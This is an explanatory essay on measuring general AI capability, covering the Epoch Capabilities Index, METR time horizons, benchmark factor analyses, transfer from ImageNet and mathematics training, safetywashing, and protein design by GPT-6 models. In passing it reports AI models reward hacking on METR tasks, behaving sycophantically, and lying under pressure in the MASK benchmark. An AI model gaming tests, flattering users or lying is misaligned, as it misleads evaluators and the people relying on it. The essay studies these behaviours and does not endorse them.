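$C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $a$ determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

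They estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with $D=2$ and $a=3$, GPT-4 should score $\sigma(-1.2)$, or about 23%, and GPT-5 should score $\sigma(1.95)$, or about 88%. If the difficulty $D$ were 0, both would score above 99%, too close together for the benchmark to be useful for comparing them.

A program finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared because other models have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, which show how much harder the newer ones are. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues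 set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true and chose it for simplicity. The formula fits fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the formula's values were set using the same scores. The formula is also less reliable for the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, which makes it difficult to estimate how hard they are.

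The gaps between models' actual and predicted scores can reveal specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have concentrated on different abilities.

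Epoch AI now maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

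Separate indices now cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have rated higher in software engineering than in general and lower in mathematics, although the mathematics difference was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A model that rates lower in mathematics than in general can still be better at mathematics than most other models.

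### What the units mean

Epoch AI treats the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from assumptions in the formula, as they do for IQ. The algebra supports this. If $\theta=e^{C}$ and $\delta=e^{D}$, the same formula becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{\theta^{a}}{\theta^{a}+\delta^{a}}$$

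Predictions are the same whether capability is measured by $C$ or $\theta$, so no benchmark result can show which measure is better. But progress looks steady in $C$ and exponential in $\theta$. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units of $C$ a year, which is equivalent to 73% a year in $\theta$.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024. The steeper slope is evidence that something changed when reasoning models arrived, but "nearly twice as fast" applies only to this scale.

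### METR's time horizon

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index has no human score for comparison. METR instead measures capability by a model's **time horizon**, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

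$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. If $\beta=1$, an agent with a four-hour horizon should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, with $\ln h$ as the capability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. The difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of other AI models, whereas METR measures it by timing people.

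METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own. It also doesn't mean that every task of that length has an even chance of success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

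Time horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days when it combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* uses only recent models and finds tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 110 days. Both can be right, because a single trend line through all the years since 2019 hides any recent acceleration.

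The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set contains 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It says the margins of error are still very wide. The results also depend on statistical choices, and in March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected them.

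METR thinks the human times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. But counting only successful attempts could make them too short, if the slowest people tend to give up or run out of time.

A more basic limit is that the tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but very different time horizons. Agents also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which fits the maintainers' rejection of many changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

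### How well the two scales agree

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's horizons, which had played no part in constructing it. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that both had rated and tested it on the rest:

$$h=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}\ \text{minutes}$$

This gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours, close to METR's estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$). The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data had a median $R^2$ of 0.62, which is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes some of their individual faults.

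The correlation is weaker evidence that both scales measure a general ability, because newer models do better on both, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the years will be strongly correlated. A stricter check would be whether the index predicts which of several models released in the same month has the longest horizon.

### Other explanations for a general factor

Psychologists use the term **construct validity** for the question of whether a measurement reflects what researchers intend it to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks by writing the reasoning as

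$$M\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

Measurements support a conclusion only together with further assumptions. To conclude from correlations between benchmarks that models differ in a general ability, researchers must assume mainly that nothing else would make the scores rise together. They should state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion accordingly.

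Release date could also explain the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. If release date contributes a variance of 4 to each skill and independent differences contribute 1, the correlation between the skills is $4/5$, or 0.8. That is as high as the average correlation in Zhu's data, but the correlation among models released on the same day would be zero.

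Zhu tested this on 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance they jointly explained. This is not comparable with Haznitrama and colleagues' 75%, which is a share of the total variance. The first factor was correlated with release date, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect, and it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 points. But the first factor remained the largest, so release date is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

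Model size may also explain some of the correlation between benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and rose with model size, and Kearns suspects that it is largely a proxy for size.

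Kearns then proposed a formula that includes size and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve rather than the adjustment for size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Technical choices can therefore make the general factor look more or less dominant.

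### General and specific abilities together

A general factor doesn't rule out narrower abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions by models from a leaderboard with more than 4,000 entries and six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred a **bifactor model**, in which each answer depends on a general factor $g$ and a second factor $s_k$ that belongs only to benchmark $k$:

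$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(a_0\,g+a_k\,s_k-b\big)$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_0$ and $a_k$ measure how strongly it depends on each factor. Hardy and colleagues tested each structure by using it to predict held-out answers. The bifactor model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predicted answers just as well as the bifactor model but fitted the correlations between questions worse.

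The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. Of the six specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose substantially with size. Larger models thus seem to gain more knowledge than their general advantage would predict. The factor specific to following instructions barely depended on size, but it depended strongly on how developers had fine-tuned the model. A company could therefore greatly raise a model's instruction-following score without making the model better at anything else.

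Ranking the models by the general factor also gave a different order from the leaderboard's. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. A combined score apparently separates strong models from weak ones much better than it identifies the best, because differences at the top are small enough for luck and tuning to affect the ranking.

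Even 4,000 entries contain less information than 4,000 independent models would, because many are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues tried to correct for this by including who had submitted each model, which accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for architecture. Some questions remained correlated after they had allowed for every factor, so the benchmarks share something that none of the six structures explains.

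### One ability, or many that grow together

Model size and release date may be causes of general ability rather than alternative explanations for benchmark scores. If larger models do better at almost everything because training taught them more, adjusting for size removes part of the ability researchers want to measure. Zhu makes the same point about release date, since newer models are trained on better data with better methods.

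The correlations can't show whether training improves one ability that all tasks draw on or many separate abilities at once. If there is one ability, practice that improves it on one task should help with the others. Xi and colleagues' experiments fit separate abilities better, since training in one environment raised scores in the others by only about three points. But they used small models, and pretraining on trillions of tokens may work differently from practice in an online shop.

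Developers may also create correlations between benchmarks by training for the same popular ones. Epoch AI warns that this can inflate its index, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. But this training can't explain all of the agreement between benchmarks, because model rankings agreed even more closely after Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt prepared every model equally.

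The choice of tests also matters. Zhu had to leave out the only benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore looked for tests of more basic abilities and adapted three from neuropsychology. In the first, the model infers the missing cell in a grid of patterns; in the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself; and in the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

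The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average, and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns. This suggests that the two visual tests measure an ability most standard benchmarks miss. The evidence is thin, though, because the study tested only ten models and had ARC-AGI-2 scores for six of them. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 could reflect a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

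A factor that summarises differences between models doesn't have to correspond to the general factor in human intelligence. Models did worse on images than on text in all three tests. GPT-5's score in one version of the box search rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information. The people in the study searched about equally well in either format, and mostly lost points because they forgot where they had looked.

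### Two tests that disagree

Companies increasingly choose models by their scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu asked whether four of these measure anything that ordinary benchmarks do not. The four were GDPval (a set of professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (in which agents work at a command line), and two tests of agents that converse and use tools.

The structural test checks whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own. After Zhu adjusted for release date, only one factor stood out from random data, so the four did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded on the same one, but the rule fixed in advance did not justify keeping three.

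In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. A program re-estimated the factors each time without access to the scores being predicted. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test the benchmarks contain information that a single number does not capture.

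The tests give different results partly because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to account for a lot of variance to stand out from random data, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be detectable. The predictive result is also weak evidence about economic benchmarks in particular, because the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more on average, and the predictors for each economic benchmark still included the other three economic benchmarks. When Zhu replaced the linear prediction methods with ones based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

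A single index therefore captures most of the information these benchmarks give about a model, but much of that is the difference between newer and older models. The index is less useful for choosing between two models released at about the same time. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its own combined index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, but a buyer would have had to look at the separate benchmarks to learn which was better at a particular kind of work.

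## How to judge whether a single advance is general

A combined index describes a whole model, which usually results from hundreds of changes to its design, training method, data and environments. Judging one of those changes takes different evidence. Researchers can ask five questions about it:

1. Does it help on held-out tasks that the researchers chose beforehand? This is the most direct test of generality. The choice has to come first because a useless method tried on 20 unrelated tasks has a 64% chance of at least one false success at the usual 5% significance level.
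2. Does it beat a well-tuned baseline that uses the same compute? If so, the method deserves the credit, though perhaps only for the task in question.
3. Does the gain persist as models grow? A trend needs results at several sizes.
4. Does anything else get worse? An average can rise while some abilities decline.
5. Do people who did not invent it adopt it? Laboratories that pay for their own training runs have good reason to drop what doesn't work. But adoption can take years and follow fashion, and companies seldom announce what they tried and abandoned.

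### From ImageNet to other pictures

Vision researchers long assumed that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy would also do better on other images. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this on 12 other datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures. It used 16 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The paper converted each accuracy $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a one-point gain means more near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 on this scale, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

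"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" compares networks' accuracy on ImageNet with their average accuracy on other datasets. The correlation was 0.99 when networks trained on ImageNet were frozen and only a simple classifier was trained on their output. It was 0.96 when the whole network was trained further on the new pictures. It fell to 0.55 when the same designs were trained from random parameters, so that only the design carried over. In that last case, the correlation was 0.86 on datasets with at least 10,000 training images, but only 0.29 on smaller ones.

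Kornblith and colleagues found that some ways of raising ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy on other datasets. Four common training choices, including dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when the researchers froze the networks after ImageNet training, these choices lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The drop was much smaller when they continued training the whole network on those datasets.

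All 12 datasets consisted of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt therefore fine-tuned 19 models, from AlexNet to recent designs, on each of six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes (*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, 2023). Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in that accuracy was associated with a gain of about three points in identifying proteins in microscope images and one point in recognising animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The gain was half a point or less for eye disease, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images.

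A better design can't help much on a task that is nearly solved. This probably explains the result on satellite images, where most models scored above 99%. It doesn't explain the result on eye scans, where there was still room for improvement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors, the best single model from a competition on the same data scored 0.927. Fang and colleagues raised their models' scores by at least 0.03 by training on more scans, larger images and more randomly altered copies of each image. With these changes, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 and a similar 152-layer network scored 0.890.

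Similarity to ImageNet was a poor guide to which datasets would benefit from progress on it. Microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, benefited most, while ordinary photographs of leaves hardly benefited. For four of the six datasets, a model's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did, so the practical datasets have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. Designs kept their ImageNet ranking on ImageNot, but its pictures also came from the web, so this doesn't show whether progress carries over to other kinds of images. Progress on ImageNet was general across web photographs, but much less so beyond them.

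### Whether mathematics improves other abilities

Mathematics has played a similar role for language models, because a program can easily check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by imitation often lost some.

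Those models also differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of the model learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another made its own attempts and earned a reward for correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
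|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, on which both methods raised the score from 10.7 to more than 65. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation raised it only to 37.5.

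The large loss on other language tasks may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The imitating model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content. The usual version asks a yes-or-no question, so a model could score about 50% by guessing. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely answered in the expected format. That is still a fault for anyone using the model, but a little further training might fix it.

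Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The sign of the index is more informative than its size. A relative gain is the change in score divided by the original score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the index. After reinforcement learning, the index for other language tasks was 29.3, and almost nine-tenths of that came from one test, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The index can also be large because its denominator, the relative gain in mathematics, is small. A second imitating model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning because it improved much less at mathematics.

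Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method had changed the model. They had the trained models write text, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. On a request for a resignation email, the rank differed for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and for 158 after imitation, including many repetitions of "Wait". This fits how the methods work, since reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing, even where that is unhelpful.

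Work on agents in 2026 gives a less favourable picture of reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues found that practice in one environment improved scores in others by only about three points, with some large losses. The choice of starting model may explain part of the difference from Huan and colleagues' results. Xi and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues used a base model, which reinforcement learning could also have taught to answer in the requested form. Agents in a new environment also have to cope with unfamiliar observations and actions. Jin and colleagues report a better result. Practice at writing web applications helped their model on tasks outside their main benchmarks without harming the other abilities they tested. Their model has 124 billion parameters, many times more than Xi and colleagues' models, but nobody has trained small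 and large models in the same environment to test whether size explains the better result.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Safety researchers often want a gain that is not general, so they ask whether a method makes a model safer in a way that ordinary progress would not. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting general improvements as progress on safety, and proposes a way to detect it.

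They first computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum of 12 ordinary benchmarks that varies most between models. It captured about 71% of the variance. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, assuming no ties. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer:

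| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
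| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. More capable models tended to behave worse on the last two.

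Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p_c$ is the share of right answers among those given with confidence $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(c-p_c)^2]+\mathbb{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]$$

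Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09 (lower is better), although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but it is still suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

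By the same reasoning, even if TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability, a particular method might raise them while leaving capability unchanged. Researchers can test for this by predicting a model's safety score from its capability score and checking whether the new method raises the safety score above the prediction. A property that correlates strongly with capability can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more useful whatever the cause. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

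The low correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The true correlation for Discrim-Eval, measured at 0.33, could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Kearns suspects that a single capability factor largely tracks model size, and that may well be true here, because the correlations with training compute were often almost the same as those with capability. This matters little when the aim is to find out whether making models bigger would be enough. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have changed these relationships by training against faults such as sycophancy.

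In 2025, some of the same researchers applied the idea in a benchmark called MASK, which separates what a model believes from what it says under pressure to lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

A new ability is strong evidence of generality if the developers never trained the model for it, because they can't have tuned the model to the test. Protein design by general-purpose language models is a possible example. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that these models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which researchers usually use specialised models such as RFdiffusion.

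In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. The company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to test. The hit rate therefore reflects the whole combination of models. Researchers could isolate GPT-6.2's contribution by keeping the specialised models and replacing only its shapes with those from an older language model or from RFdiffusion. RFdiffusion's original paper reported a hit rate of 19%, but a fair comparison would need the same targets and candidate selection.

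The second experiment was about sequences instead of shapes. The models rewrote the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached. This is an easier problem because the original antibodies already worked.

In computer tests of building a protein around a required fragment, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, while the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. The models were still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, and memorised material may have helped them on some benchmarks.

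The breadth of these results is good evidence that the models can apply general reasoning and programming to a specialised field. It is weaker evidence that this ability was unplanned, because outsiders can't check how much the models were trained on protein data or protein tasks.

### Four cases compared

The Transformer has a clearer history. As Kearns notes, its inventors proposed it specifically for machine translation, so its later success on other tasks can't have come from tuning the design to them. The table applies the five tests to it and to three other cases:

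| Test | Transformer | Muon | Practice in one environment | Recent rise on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Works on most kinds of text and on images | Works on images and text | Large gain on harder tasks there, about three points elsewhere | Unclear, since the fixes are public |
| Equal compute, tuned baseline | About 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in small models | About 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW | No such comparison | No such comparison |
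| Larger scale | Gain seems to grow | Still helps at 30 billion parameters, by a disputed amount | Known only for 3 and 7 billion parameters | No single method to scale up |
| No loss elsewhere | LSTMs can be better at very small scale | Mixed results at 72 billion parameters | Sometimes a large loss | Needs other benchmarks |
| Independent adoption | Nearly all language models | Several large laboratories | Common for the method, unknown for these environments | OpenAI no longer reports the score |

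The rise in SWE-bench Verified scores rates poorly for generality partly because it is a result, not a method. Many changes to models, data and harnesses produced it, and some of them may be very general. To find out, researchers would have to test each change separately.

### When the tests conflict

An advance can fail the tests of generality and still be worth having. A clinic that screens for eye disease would welcome a better way to train models on eye scans, even if the method didn't help with photographs of birds. RFdiffusion is useful for designing proteins even though it can't write emails. If an advance makes a model worse at other tasks, that matters most when one model has to serve everybody. It matters less to a company that trains a separate copy for its online shop, because the company can keep the original for other work.

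Tests at equal compute and at larger scale can also give conflicting results. Based on a careful small experiment, researchers would have rejected Chinchilla's rule, for example, and might accept a method that stops helping as models grow. Testing at several small sizes reduces both risks, but the trend may still change beyond the largest size a researcher can afford. Small groups therefore often have to publish a promising trend and wait for a richer laboratory to try the method at scale, as happened with Muon.
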